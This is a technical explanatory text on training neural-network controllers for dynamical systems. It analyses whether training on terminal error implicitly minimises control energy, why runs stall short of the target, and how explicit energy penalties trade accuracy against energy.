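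Smaller initial parameters therefore helped, as expected from the theory. But these figures come from selected learning rates, and they measure energy without error. A constant signal that reaches the target uses 8 per cent more energy than the minimum, so the signal with the 3.5 per cent gap must have varied a little or stopped slightly short of the target. The smaller gap may also be too small for the simulation to resolve, because dividing the interval into 100 steps can shift the minimum by more than that.

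With the same network, a start at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.15, gradient descent settled near the best constant control, at an energy of about 0.17, while Adam came closer to the decaying optimal signal. In a slightly smaller network, plots of the loss around the solution showed a lower-energy solution nearby that gradient descent had not reached.

The induced update helps explain why the signal is constant. With all weights at 0.1, a small change in the output bias changes the signal by the same amount, while an equal change in any other parameter has at most about a fifth of that effect. Gradient descent therefore starts by changing mainly the output bias, which shifts the signal equally at every moment. Adam takes steps of similar size even for parameters with small gradients, so the shape of the signal can also change.

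This does not explain why Adam approached the optimal shape instead of some other time-varying signal. Böttcher and Asikis leave the analysis of adaptive optimizers to future work. Their result also does not show that Adam is better in general, since in the two-parameter controller it uses more energy than gradient descent from some starting points and less from others.

### Depth and constant signals

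More layers also tended to reduce the energy. Böttcher and Asikis trained networks with one to nine layers and up to 1,100 neurons on the running example, using Adam for 100 rounds. The energy moved towards 0.5 as they added layers, while the loss stayed small. Adding layers reduced the energy more than adding neurons did.

These networks had no bias terms and used tanh activations, so their output at t = 0 was always zero. The simplest such controller, u = wt, reaches the target only when w = −2, which gives an energy of 0.667. To approach the constant −1, a network must change its output steeply just after t = 0, and extra layers make this easier. At least part of the benefit of depth in this test may therefore come from the signals a deep network can easily produce rather than from a preference for low energy.

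For the block that slides against friction, the optimal force is a constant 1. Böttcher trained networks with six neurons per layer and initially set every weight and bias to 0.01. With at least eight hidden layers, the squared terminal error fell below 10⁻⁷ within 100 rounds, while single-layer networks failed to approximate the optimal force, however wide they were. The initial values probably contributed to this difference. Each additional layer multiplies any variation over time by about 0.06, so less than a billionth of it remains after eight layers, and the network's initial output is almost constant, like the optimal force.

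Adding layers helps less reliably when the best signal varies over time. In the system dx/dt = x + u, deeper networks used less energy on average, but the loss often increased with the number of layers. Many deep networks with few neurons learned a nearly constant signal. Two of the configurations that Böttcher and Asikis single out as successful had 30 neurons in total, one with a single layer and the other with eight. In the two-state system, a constant signal leaves a large error because no constant signal reaches the target.

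Böttcher and Asikis recommend a constant controller as a baseline when the optimal signal is unknown or probably varies little. Its only trainable parameter is a bias, so in the running example training reaches the minimum-energy control from every starting value. A larger network's low energy is more informative if it is lower than this baseline's at the same terminal error.

### Experiments on oscillator networks

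In the largest tests, a controller had to synchronize coupled oscillators, each with its own natural frequency, by strengthening the coupling between them. Böttcher and colleagues used 225 oscillators on four kinds of network: complete, random, square lattice and small-world, which combines local links with a few long-range ones. A single control signal acted on all the oscillators. The neural controller had one hidden layer with two neurons, all weights started at 0.001, and training lasted only two rounds of stochastic gradient descent.

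They compared it with the adjoint-gradient method, the conventional method they had also used in their speed comparison. The neural controller synchronized the oscillators slightly faster on all four networks and used a similar amount of energy. But they had tuned its settings, including the number of training rounds, so that its energy and degree of synchronization would be in the same range as the conventional method's. The similar energies therefore show that suitable settings exist, but not that training finds a low energy without such tuning.

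The comparison also gives little evidence of how close either method came to the minimum. The conventional method weighted the energy term by only 10⁻⁷, so the term had little influence unless the remaining synchronization error was extremely small. In the larger test with 2,500 oscillators, the neural controller used 0.45 per cent more energy than the conventional method and achieved almost the same synchronization. Böttcher and Asikis later noted that in the high-dimensional tasks of this earlier work, the neural controller had learned a constant approximation of the optimal control.

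For closed-loop controllers, Asikis and colleagues attribute the low energies to the same induced gradient descent, the initial weights and the behaviour of the numerical solver. They report that their controllers use less energy and perform better than existing feedback controllers on large networks. The minimum energy for such nonlinear systems is often unknown, so such a comparison can show that a controller uses less energy than others, but not that it is close to optimal.

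### Whether training minimizes energy by itself

Böttcher and colleagues write that their method "minimizes the control energy" without calculating that energy. This is exactly true when gradient descent adjusts the control signal of a linear system directly, starting from zero. When a neural network produces the signal, it is at best approximately true, and how closely it holds depends on the task and the settings. The experiments support the narrower claim that a controller trained only on terminal error can end close to the minimum energy, given small initial weights and suitable settings. *Implicit energy regularization of neural ordinary-differential-equation control* itself stresses that the result depends on the initial weights.

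Training still requires tuning when energy is left out of the loss. Böttcher and Asikis acknowledge that this approach replaces the search for a penalty weight μ with a search for hyperparameters, such as the initial weights and the learning rate, that lead training to the desired solution. Checking whether that search succeeded still requires measuring the energy of the trained controllers and comparing only those with the same terminal error.

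## How training on terminal error stops at cheap, inaccurate controllers

The terminal loss measures only the final error, so a controller that saves energy by falling short of the target should never score better than one that reaches it. Training runs still end with such controllers. Often the run was stopped too early, and the apparent saving is the energy the controller would have needed to bring the system the rest of the way to the target. In other runs, the gradient shrinks to zero or nearly zero while the controller still leaves the system far from its target.

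At a fixed point of training that misses the target, no small change in any parameter would, to first order, bring the final state closer to the target. In the running example, a network with a bias in its output layer has no such fixed points. Raising this bias slightly raises the push equally at every moment and moves the final state by the same amount, so the gradient is zero only when the miss is zero. The same holds for dx/dt = x + u, where the final state moves by 1.72 times the change in the bias. If a controller with this bias misses the target in either system, training has therefore not reached a fixed point, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

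With two state components, the output bias guarantees less, because the gradient can also vanish when the miss is at right angles to every shift that the parameters can produce.

### Too few rounds

The two-parameter controller u = wt + b shows how energy builds up during training. From (0, 0), gradient descent keeps the signal in the shape −0.8(1 + t/2) throughout and only increases its size. When a fraction r of the miss is left, the two costs are

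L = r²/2 and E = 0.507(1 − r)²

When half the error remains, the controller therefore uses a quarter of its final energy. At a learning rate of 0.1, each round removes one eighth of the remaining error. After 18 rounds the loss has fallen by 99 per cent, but the energy is still 17 per cent below its final value. More rounds would close this gap, because the controller has not yet reached a fixed point.

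The energy rises steadily here because training starts from a zero signal. Small initial weights help a finished run end near the minimum energy, but they also keep the energy low in an unfinished run. If a run starts with a large signal and stops early, it can end with too much energy.

### Directions that converge slowly

When the state has several components, training can finish in one direction long before it finishes in another. Suppose again that gradient descent adjusts the control signal of a linear system directly, without a network. If m is the vector x(T) − x\*, one step changes the signal by −ηB′e^(A′(T−t))m. This moves the final state by −ηWm, where W is the controllability Gramian, so the new miss is (I − ηW)m. Along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the miss by

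1 − ηλ

The directions that take the most energy have the smallest eigenvalues, so they converge most slowly. The table shows results for the two-state system going from (1, 0.5) towards (0, 0), starting from a zero signal with η = 0.25.

| Training steps | Error left in the easy direction | Error left in the hard direction | Terminal error | Control energy E | Share of the energy for exact arrival |
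|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.51 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 98% | 0.84 | 1.41 | 19% |
| 20 | 0% | 73% | 0.62 | 1.91 | 26% |
| 100 | 0% | 21% | 0.18 | 5.11 | 70% |
| 300 | 0% | 1% | 0.008 | 7.16 | 99% |

The first training step lowers the loss by 94 per cent, because most of the initial gap lies in the easy direction. After 20 steps the loss has fallen by 97 per cent, but the controller uses only about a quarter of the energy it needs. Any signal needs at least 1.85 in energy to reach a terminal error of 0.62, so the partly trained controller lies almost on the energy-error frontier. Someone who saw only its energy and error could mistake it for a deliberate compromise between the two.

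A higher learning rate helps only a little. Above 0.51, the error in the easy direction grows with each step, and even at 0.51 each step removes only about 3 per cent of the error in the hard direction. Training does worse on the task from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, −1), where most of the gap lies in the hard direction. After 20 steps at η = 0.25, the error has fallen only from 2.39 to 1.45, and the controller uses 8 per cent of the energy needed.

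Stopping once the loss falls below a threshold can end training in this slow phase. In the first task, a threshold of 0.01 would end training after 115 steps, when the controller uses 76 per cent of the energy needed to reach the target exactly.

### Early stopping as a hidden energy penalty

Statisticians have studied the same effect in least-squares regression, where they call it early stopping. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, prove that every step of gradient descent from zero gives the exact solution to a least-squares problem with a penalty on the squared coefficients. The penalty is larger in directions where the data vary little, and it shrinks as training continues.

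Their result carries over to control, with the control signal in place of the coefficients. After k steps, the signal minimizes the terminal loss plus an energy penalty whose weight differs between directions:

μ = λ / ((1 − ηλ)⁻ᵏ − 1)

In the two-state system after 20 steps, μ is 0.17 in the hard direction and nearly zero in the easy one. The loss contains no energy term, but stopping at step 20 gives the same controller as adding one with these weights. Ali and colleagues also compare early stopping with a uniform penalty of weight 1/(ηk), which is 0.2 here. The uniform penalty would leave 76 per cent of the error in the hard direction and 5 per cent in the easy one, so the two methods give similar but not identical controllers.

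In regression, stopping training early can improve a model's predictions. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) explains that, with suitable learning rates, the error from not fully learning the signal falls during training while the error from fitting noise rises. The best time to stop balances the two. A control task with a known system and one fixed target has no noise to fit, so stopping early saves energy only by making the controller less accurate.

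Sonthalia and colleagues extend the analysis to learning rates that change during training. The fraction of the error left in a direction is the product of 1 − ηλ over all steps, with each step's own η. If the rate falls too quickly, this product does not tend to zero. With a rate of 0.25/k² at step k, 97 per cent of the error in the hard direction remains however long training continues. With 0.25/k, the error tends to zero, but halving it takes about 10¹⁹ steps. In both cases the parameters almost stop moving while the gradient is still far from zero, so the loss curve can be flat even when training has not reached a fixed point.

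These figures apply to direct changes in the control signal. In a network, the speed in each direction also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the signal, and Adam changes it further by rescaling the steps. On the second two-state task, Böttcher and Asikis reached low losses after a few hundred rounds of Adam, with two hidden layers of 14 neurons. For the first task, *Implicit energy regularization of neural ordinary-differential-equation control* reports a run of 30,000 rounds that ended close to the minimum energy. The hard direction therefore slows training but doesn't necessarily prevent it from reaching a good controller.

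### Optimizer swings

In the constant-push test, Böttcher and Asikis saw Adam overshoot, which temporarily made the controller use too little energy. If the push is too weak by a small fraction δ, the loss is δ²/2, but the energy falls by a fraction of about 2δ. A 5 per cent dip in energy therefore raises the loss by only 0.0003, which is easy to overlook on a plot of the whole run.

An overshoot saves energy only if the push approaches its final value from above. A push that grows from zero overshoots by becoming too strong, which uses too much energy. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate of 0.01 doesn't overshoot, and removes about 3 per cent of the miss per round. The low-energy controllers in the Adam run were not fixed points, and further training corrected them.

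Swings can also continue late into training. Böttcher trained a network to order stock for a business with random demand, where both unsold goods and shortages cost money. The average cost began to oscillate after around 4,500 rounds, because small changes in the weights caused large changes in cost. It approached the optimum after about 6,000 rounds. He kept the parameters from the round with the lowest cost. Keeping the best round also works for a controller if that round is chosen by terminal loss and at least one round of the run was accurate.

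### Depth, width and near-constant signals

When Böttcher and Asikis varied the depth and width of networks controlling dx/dt = x + u, deeper networks tended to use less energy but sometimes had a higher loss. The same happened on the second two-state task. The networks in both sweeps had up to 90 neurons, divided evenly among one to nine layers, and were trained for 500 rounds with Adam. A nine-layer network with 20 neurons had about two per layer. Many of the deep, narrow networks produced nearly constant control signals.

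For dx/dt = x + u, the best constant signal reaches the target with only slightly more energy than the minimum, so a constant signal is not a serious failure. A network with an output bias can produce that signal, so if its loss on this task is high, its training has not converged.

In the two-state system, by contrast, the best constant push for the task from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, −1) is −0.67. Its energy is 0.22, less than 1 per cent of the minimum needed to reach the target exactly, but it misses the target by 2.04, compared with 2.39 with no push at all. A near-constant signal therefore looks extremely efficient on a plot of energy alone. Some of the apparent benefit of depth in this sweep probably comes from networks that barely moved the system towards its target.

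A small example shows how training can settle on a constant signal even when the network could produce a better one. Take the controller

u = awt + b

in which a and w are weights in successive layers. It can produce the signal −11.5 + 26.9t, which reaches the target with only about 2 per cent more energy than the minimum. But if a and w are both zero and b is −0.67, the gradient for a is zero because it is proportional to w, and the gradient for w is zero because it is proportional to a. The bias already has its best value for a constant signal. This is a true fixed point with a large miss.

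The constant-signal solution is also unstable. If a and w are slightly positive, training makes them grow, and the control signal eventually starts to vary. The growth is slow at first, especially in deeper networks, because the gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others. With eight weights of 0.1 in a row, this product is one ten-millionth. A run can easily end on this plateau, before the signal has begun to vary. The plateau may explain the near-constant signals in the sweeps, but this isn't established, because Adam partly compensates for small gradients.

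Depth did not always cause problems, since a network with six layers and 20 neurons in total had a small loss and an energy close to the optimum on the two-state task. Böttcher and Asikis found that four to six hidden layers with about five to ten neurons each worked well in their tests. They give the optimal energy of the two-state task as about 34, while the Gramian formula gives 31.8. Judged against their figure, a controller with an energy of 33 would seem to use too little energy to reach the target, although it could reach it exactly.

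The number of rounds also limits what a network can learn. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in each round. Böttcher trained the sliding-block controllers for 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.005, so a typical parameter could move by at most about 0.5, while the force had to rise from almost nothing to 1. The short run may therefore partly explain why the single-layer networks failed in that test.

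### Inactive units

Because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, its gradient there is also zero. To see the consequence, reverse the running example so that the target is +1, and use the controller

u = max(0, wt + b)

If b and w + b are both negative, the output is zero throughout. The controller uses no energy and misses the target by 1. Its gradient is exactly zero, so it is at a fixed point, and small changes in the parameters do not help it escape. If w and b start at random values between −1 and 1, this happens in three eighths of starts.

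Training can also switch off a unit that was working. Starting from w = 0 and b = 3, where the push is too strong, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1.5 gives w = −1.5 and b = 0. The output is then zero throughout, and further training doesn't change it. A bias outside the ReLU, as in max(0, wt) + b, prevents this because it still receives a gradient when the unit is inactive.

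Böttcher avoided inactive units in the stock-ordering problem by using a continuously differentiable exponential linear unit (CELU). For a negative input z, it outputs α(exp(z/α) − 1), where α is a positive constant, so its slope is exp(z/α) instead of zero. Training can then recover, though perhaps very slowly, since the slope is only 0.000045 when α = 1 and the input is −10.

An inactive controller would lower its loss by acting, but it stays inactive because it receives no gradient. It resembles an idle policy in reinforcement learning, except that an idle policy does nothing because acting would reduce its reward.

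### Local optima and wrong branches

Training may also stop at a local optimum, where every small change in the parameters raises the loss but a distant set of parameters would give a lower loss. Böttcher and Asikis looked for local optima by plotting the loss along random directions around trained controllers for dx/dt = x + u. Around the solution that gradient descent found, they saw two valleys separated by a plateau. However, that solution reached the target, because it was close to the best constant control input. The plot also covers only two directions in a parameter space with dozens of dimensions, so the valleys may connect elsewhere.

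Elastic objects give clearer examples of training that gets stuck far from the target. In *Neural Control*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained open-loop controllers to bend a thin elastic strip by moving its ends. The strip can have several stable shapes for the same end positions, such as a C and its mirror image. The shape it takes depends on how the ends got there.

In the shape task, the loss was the squared difference in curvature between the final shape and the target shape. When the controller trained on the whole movement, the loss fell quickly at first, but the strip often became trapped in the wrong shape. After 500 updates, the best loss averaged 0.0084 over four cases, with a standard deviation of 0.012. Tong and colleagues then divided the movement into short segments and trained a new controller for each, starting from the shape the strip had reached. The average fell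 to 0.00000004. Training on the whole movement worked well on the simpler task of bringing one point of the strip to a target position.

A strip in the wrong shape may be at a local optimum, since small changes in the movement cannot turn one stable shape into another. The gradient may also be wrong near the points where the strip snaps between shapes, because Tong and colleagues save computation by treating the strip's response to movement of its ends as constant over each short step.

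In *Self-Consistent Neural Control*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the gradient is at most proportional to how quickly the object's stiffness changes along the movement. To test how much this matters, they added a penalty on changes in stiffness and compared the results with the original method on rods, thin-walled tubes, measuring tapes and Slinky-like springs. The original method avoided unwanted changes, such as new kinks or excessive stretching, in 10 of 24 cases, compared with 20 when the penalty was added. The penalty reduced the average loss for tubes by a factor of more than 30, but the two methods performed about equally well for rods, whose response changes smoothly.

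These results suggest that inaccurate gradients cause some of the failures. Both studies show how training on terminal error can get stuck, but neither reports control energy, so they don't show whether the resulting controllers use little of it.

### Telling the causes apart

The most informative measurement is the raw gradient, before Adam rescales it and the learning rate multiplies it. If the controller misses the target and this gradient is clearly nonzero, training has not reached a fixed point. The table lists what to expect in each case and a test that helps confirm it.

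| Cause | Gradient while the controller misses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rounds | Not zero | Train for longer at a constant learning rate and see whether the loss keeps falling |
| Slow direction | Not zero, but much smaller than at the start | Split the miss into its components along the Gramian's eigenvectors |
| Learning rate lowered too soon | Not zero | Raise the learning rate and see whether the loss starts falling again |
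| Optimizer swing | Not zero, and reverses between rounds | Compare neighbouring rounds, then repeat with a lower learning rate |
| Near-constant signal on a plateau | Close to zero | Measure how much the signal varies over time, then change the weights slightly and continue |
| Inactive units | Exactly zero if they block the whole output | Count the units whose output is zero at every moment |
| Local optimum or wrong branch | Close to zero, or inaccurate | Restart from other initial parameters, and check the gradient against small trial changes |

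A plot of the loss should use a logarithmic scale. In the two-state example, the loss falls by about 3 per cent per step throughout the slow phase, which appears as a straight downward line on a logarithmic scale but looks flat on a linear one.

One test is sometimes not enough to tell whether the architecture or the training is at fault. In the second two-state task, the best constant push and an unfinished run of direct gradient descent both leave more than 99 per cent of the squared miss in the hard direction. We can tell them apart by looking at the control signal, which already varies over time in the unfinished run. If the minimum-energy control is known, we can also train the same network to copy it. If the network succeeds but does not find that control when trained on the terminal loss, the architecture is adequate and the problem lies in the training.

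## How an energy penalty moves the fixed points of training

When the loss contains only the terminal error, training the controller u = wt + b can end anywhere on a line of fixed points, all of which give a controller that reaches the target. Adding the energy penalty μE replaces this line with a single fixed point, where the controller stops short of the target.

### From a line to a point

In the running example the miss is m = w/2 + b + 1, and the energy of the signal is

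E = ½ (w²/3 + wb + b²)

At a fixed point of training on L + μE, the derivatives for w and b are both zero:

m/2 + μ(w/3 + b/2) = 0

m + μ(w/2 + b) = 0

Subtracting half of the second equation from the first leaves μw/12 = 0. For any positive μ, w must therefore be 0, and the second equation gives

b = −1/(1 + μ)

The controller outputs this constant, and the state ends at −1/(1 + μ). The terminal error is μ/(1 + μ) and the energy is 1/(2(1 + μ)²).

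| Penalty weight μ | Control signal | Terminal error | Terminal loss L | Control energy E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.1% | 0.0000005 | 0.499 |
| 0.01 | −0.990 | 1% | 0.00005 | 0.490 |
| 0.1 | −0.909 | 9% | 0.004 | 0.413 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | −0.091 | 91% | 0.413 | 0.004 |

All of these signals are constant, so they lie on the energy-error frontier.

The starting point and the optimizer no longer affect where training converges, because L + μE has a single minimum in this example. As μ shrinks towards zero, that minimum approaches w = 0 and b = −1, the minimum-energy control. A very small penalty therefore acts as a tie-breaker between controllers that all reach the target.

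*Tikhonov-Regularized Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Terminal-State Distributed Optimal Control* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) uses a penalty in this way for problems such as heating a material to a given temperature profile. Infinitely many heating patterns produce the same final profile, and without a penalty training can settle on one that oscillates rapidly. For linear systems and reachable targets, the penalized solution approaches a unique control as the penalty weight tends to zero, although many sets of network parameters can produce that control. The penalty also increases with how quickly the control changes in space and time, so the paper's "minimum-energy control" favours smoothness and may not have the lowest E.

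### Why any penalty causes a miss

If a constant push stops a distance r short of the target, then as the push weakens, the loss r²/2 rises at a rate of r and the energy (1 − r)²/2 falls at a rate of 1 − r. At the target, r is zero, so weakening the push slightly saves energy while barely increasing the loss.

With μ = 0.01, for example, stopping 0.001 short raises L by 0.0000005 but lowers μE by 0.00001, twenty times as much. Weakening the push further keeps reducing L + μE until L rises as fast as μE falls, at r = μ(1 − r), which again gives the error μ/(1 + μ). This happens for every positive μ because the slope of a squared error is zero at the target. Kwon (2026), in *Quantitative Soft-to-Hard Terminal Constraint Convergence for the Heat Equation*, notes that some non-squared penalties on missing the target avoid the problem.

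The error is easy to overlook on a plot of the loss because, for small μ, the error is proportional to μ but the loss is proportional to μ². An error of 1 per cent gives a loss of only 0.00005.

The gradient of L alone is not zero at the new fixed point. For the bias it equals μ/(1 + μ), and the gradient of μE is equal and opposite. To check whether a penalized run has finished, we therefore need the gradient of the whole objective.

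The same reasoning applies to anything else that enters the loss as a squared error. Nguyen and Ta train one network for the control and another for the state, and use squared penalties to make the state obey the physical equation and the starting condition. With an energy penalty, training can then also save energy by letting the predicted state violate the equation slightly. In the running example set up this way, with an energy weight of 0.01 and all other weights at 1, the predicted state misses the target by 0.0098, while the real system, driven by the same control, misses by 0.0196. When Nguyen and Ta choose the weight on the target, they guard against this by solving the equation with the learned control and measuring where the system actually ends.

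### Fast and slow phases of training

Training approaches the new fixed point much faster across the old line of fixed points than along it, because the objective's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, is much larger in that direction. Across the line, the curvature is about 1.25 and comes almost entirely from the terminal loss. Along the line, the terminal loss is flat, so only the penalty contributes, and the curvature is about μ/15.

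In each round, gradient descent shrinks the distance to the fixed point by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the controller halves its distance from the old line in about five rounds, but takes about 10,400 rounds to halve the remaining distance along the line. Even with a learning rate of 1.5, close to the limit of stability, halving the distance along the line takes about 700 rounds.

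The table follows such a run from w = 4 and b = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and μ = 0.01.

| Round | w | Terminal error | Control energy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.17 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 0.0091 | 0.728 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 0.0092 | 0.701 |
| 10,000 | 1.23 | 0.0095 | 0.554 |
| 50,000 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.490 |

Without a penalty, the run from this start ends at an energy of 0.740. After 100 rounds, the penalized controller already has almost all of the error that the penalty will cause, but it has saved less than 2 per cent of the energy. Most of the saving comes from flattening the signal, which takes tens of thousands of rounds. If training stops early, a small penalty can therefore make the controller less accurate without reducing its energy use much.

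Halving μ roughly halves the final error but doubles the time the drift takes. Adam's rescaling of small gradients may shorten the drift. The drift is also faster if gradient descent adjusts the control signal directly. Each round then shrinks the part of the signal that has no effect on the final state by a fraction ημ, so that part halves in about 700 rounds at the same settings.

### The error left in each direction

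For a linear system with controllability Gramian W, the best penalized signal has the same form as the minimum-energy control, but with W + μI in place of W:

u(t) = B′ e^(A′(T−t)) (W + μI)⁻¹ v

It moves the final state by W(W + μI)⁻¹v instead of the full gap v. Along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, the fraction of the gap that remains is

μ/(λ + μ)

The running example has λ = 1, which gives the earlier formula. In the two-state system, λ is 3.89 in the easy direction and 0.0622 in the hard one. With μ = 0.01, the controller leaves about 0.3 per cent of the gap unclosed in the easy direction and 14 per cent in the hard one.

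The next table shows the effect on the task from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0), where reaching the target exactly takes an energy of 7.27.

| Penalty weight μ | Gap left, easy direction | Gap left, hard direction | Terminal error | Control energy E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 0.013 | 7.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 14% | 0.118 | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 62% | 0.530 | 2.27 |
| 1 | 20% | 94% | 1.059 | 0.96 |

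The same μ causes a larger error on the task from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, −1), because more of that gap lies in the hard direction. With μ = 0.01, the controller misses the target by 0.27, which is 12 per cent of the distance it would miss by without control, compared with 3 per cent on the first task.

A controller trained with an energy penalty can look like one that has not finished training, but more training does not remove the error that the penalty causes. After 20 steps of direct gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25, 74 per cent of the gap in the hard direction remains with μ = 0.01, compared with 73 per cent without a penalty. After 300 steps, 14 per cent remains with the penalty and 1 per cent without it.

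In networks with very small eigenvalues, the penalty in effect determines which parts of the task the controller carries out. In the chain whose nodes pass on half of their value, suppose the controller has to bring one node to a given value while the others stay at zero. With a weight of μ = 0.01, 1 per cent of the gap remains if that node is the first in the chain, 14 per cent if it is the third, 72 per cent if it is the fifth and 99.96 per cent if it is the tenth.

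Statisticians call a least-squares fit with this kind of uniform penalty ridge regression. It shrinks the fit most in the directions where the data vary least, as the energy penalty does where the Gramian's eigenvalues are smallest. Mathematicians call the same method Tikhonov regularization, and Kwon shows that the two problems are identical for the heat equation.

An energy penalty differs from weight decay, a common training option that penalizes the squares of a network's parameters. For the controller wt + b, a very small weight decay leads to w = −0.4 and b = −0.8, with an energy of 0.507. A very small energy penalty leads to the constant controller −1, with an energy of 0.5.

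Kwon's heat example shows the uneven shrinkage in space. A controller heats or cools a rod at every point to reach a given temperature profile at time T, while the ends stay at zero temperature. We can write any profile as a sum of sine waves, each of which behaves as a separate direction. For a horizon of 1, the eigenvalue of the nth wave is almost exactly 1/(2n²π²), because heat flow quickly smooths out fine detail. With μ = 0.01, the controller leaves 16 per cent of the broadest wave uncorrected, 44 per cent of the second and 95 per cent of the tenth, so it reproduces the overall shape of the target but blurs the details.

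With infinitely many directions, lowering μ may also reduce the error less than expected. For a profile made of finitely many waves, Kwon proves that the error eventually falls in proportion to μ. For rougher profiles that the controller can still reach with finite energy, the error is only guaranteed to fall at least as fast as the square root of μ, so reducing the penalty a hundredfold may cut the error only tenfold. The penalized problem has a solution even for profiles that would take infinite energy to reach exactly, so a successful training run does not show that the target is reachable.

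### How units and horizon change the meaning of μ

In the formula μ/(λ + μ), the size of μ matters only relative to λ, the eigenvalue of the Gramian in a given direction. To keep the error in that direction below 1 per cent, μ must be less than about a hundredth of λ. For the hard direction of the two-state system, this limit is about 0.0006.

A longer horizon increases λ and so weakens the penalty's effect. In the running example, λ equals the horizon T, so with μ = 0.01 the controller leaves 9 per cent of the gap when T is 0.1 but only 0.1 per cent when T is 10. The horizon has a stronger effect if the control signal sets an acceleration instead of a speed. Kwon considers a simple rocket whose thrust must lift it to a given height against gravity. Its eigenvalue λ is T³/3, so μ = 0.01 leaves 3 per cent of the required change in height when T is 1, but 19 per cent when T is 0.5.

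The effect of a given penalty weight also depends on the units of u. If we measure the push in the running example in units ten times smaller, the values of u become ten times larger and the energy a hundred times larger, although the physical task is the same. A weight of 0.01 then causes an error of 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Small differences in how the loss is defined also change the strength of the energy penalty. Omitting the factor of one half from the energy but keeping it in the loss doubles the effective μ. Averaging the squared error over 100 state components, instead of summing it, makes the penalty 100 times stronger. Some papers put the weight on the error instead of the energy. Kwon's factor α, for example, equals 1/μ, so a large α means a weak energy penalty.

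Since no value of μ suits every task, researchers usually train with several values and compare the results. Nguyen and Ta use the L-curve, a log-log plot of the terminal loss against the size of the control, and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. The controller at this point can be inaccurate. For perfectly trained controllers in the running example, the sharpest bend is at μ = 1, where the controller covers only half the distance. The method makes more sense when noise, imperfect training or another factor keeps the loss from falling further as μ shrinks. An engineer who needs a particular accuracy should set a limit on the terminal error and check it directly.

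### Large penalties

In a linear system, the best controller's output shrinks gradually towards zero as μ grows but stays nonzero at any finite μ. In the running example, the controller covers a tenth of the distance at μ = 9 and a hundredth at μ = 99.

In a nonlinear system, the best controller can change suddenly as μ increases. With plenty of time, moving the system dx/dt = x − x³ + u from −1 across its ridge to 1 takes an energy of about 0.5, which adds 0.5μ to the objective. Staying near −1 uses almost no energy but leaves a loss of nearly 2. The best controller crosses the ridge if μ is below about 3.7 and stays on the starting side if μ is higher.

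In this system, the penalty can also make training settle on the worse solution. When μ is between 2 and about 3.7, crossing the ridge is better, but pushing weakly and staying on the starting side is a local optimum, so gradient training that begins with a weak push can stop there. When μ is below 2, this local optimum disappears because moving closer to the ridge always lowers the objective.

### The block with friction

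A penalty can only increase the terminal loss if training finds the best controller for each μ. To see this, compare two weights, with the larger one called μ₂, and let C stand for the cost that the penalty counts. Because each controller is the best one for its own weight,

L₁ + μ₁C₁ ≤ L₂ + μ₁C₂ and L₂ + μ₂C₂ ≤ L₁ + μ₂C₁

Adding the two inequalities gives C₂ ≤ C₁, and the first inequality then gives L₁ ≤ L₂. So if a larger penalty gives a lower terminal loss in an experiment, training has not found the best controller for at least one of the two penalty weights.

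Böttcher and Asikis trained a controller to push a block against friction. The block starts at position 0 with speed 1 and has to be at position 1 with speed 1 after one unit of time. They added mechanical work to the loss with varying weights μ. The terminal loss, defined here as the squared error without the factor of one half, was lowest at a μ of about 0.002, where the work was reasonably close to the optimum. The block's path was almost the same for nearly all weights, but the force deviated visibly from the optimal constant of 1.

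The training settings probably explain why the loss was not lowest at the smallest penalty weight μ. The networks had eight layers of six neurons and trained with Adam for only 100 rounds, at a high learning rate of 0.1. Böttcher calls this configuration "deliberately non-optimized", and he and Asikis chose it because well-tuned training would have found a near-optimal force without any adjustment of μ. At such a high learning rate, the force can oscillate around its best value. The penalty's gradient changes these oscillations and may dampen them. Böttcher and Asikis kept the best model from each run, so the result also depends on how close any of the 100 rounds happened to come to the target. The random initial network weights may also account for some of the differences in loss between values of μ.

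Böttcher and Asikis reached a smaller loss without the work penalty, but the runs they compared may have used different settings. Their earlier unpenalized runs used a learning rate of 0.005, a twentieth of the rate in the penalized runs, and started with all weights at 0.01 instead of random values. They do not state which settings produced the unpenalized result they compared. If it came from the earlier runs, the difference could be due to the learning rate or the initial weights as much as to the penalty.

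Some difference in error would remain even with perfect training. At μ = 0.002, the best constant force is 0.9974, which gives a squared terminal error of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with less than 10⁻⁷ in the deep unpenalized networks. A fair test would train networks with and without the penalty from the same initial weights, at the same learning rate, until neither objective improved.

### A penalty without gradients

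*Gradient-free training of neural ODEs for system identification and control* compares Adam with ensemble Kalman inversion on the system dx/dt = x + u. Ensemble Kalman inversion trains a group of networks at once, without gradients. It uses the differences between the networks to estimate how the parameters affect the final state and the energy, then moves every network towards the desired values.

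Adam and the ensemble method each trained controllers at five energy-penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.01. The mean squared difference between the learned and optimal control signals was 0.001 to 0.0014 with Adam and 0.0004 to 0.0006 with the ensemble method. For comparison, the best constant signal would give a mean squared difference of 0.026. The ensemble method needed four or five rounds and Adam needed 90 to 100, but each ensemble round took about ten times as long.

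The same μ gave a larger penalty in the ensemble method than in Adam, because the ensemble method divides each part of the loss by an assumed noise level. With the values used in the study, its effective penalty was 30μ for the first three rounds and 15μ after that. At the largest μ, a perfectly trained controller would miss the target by 4.5 per cent with the ensemble method and by 0.3 per cent with Adam.

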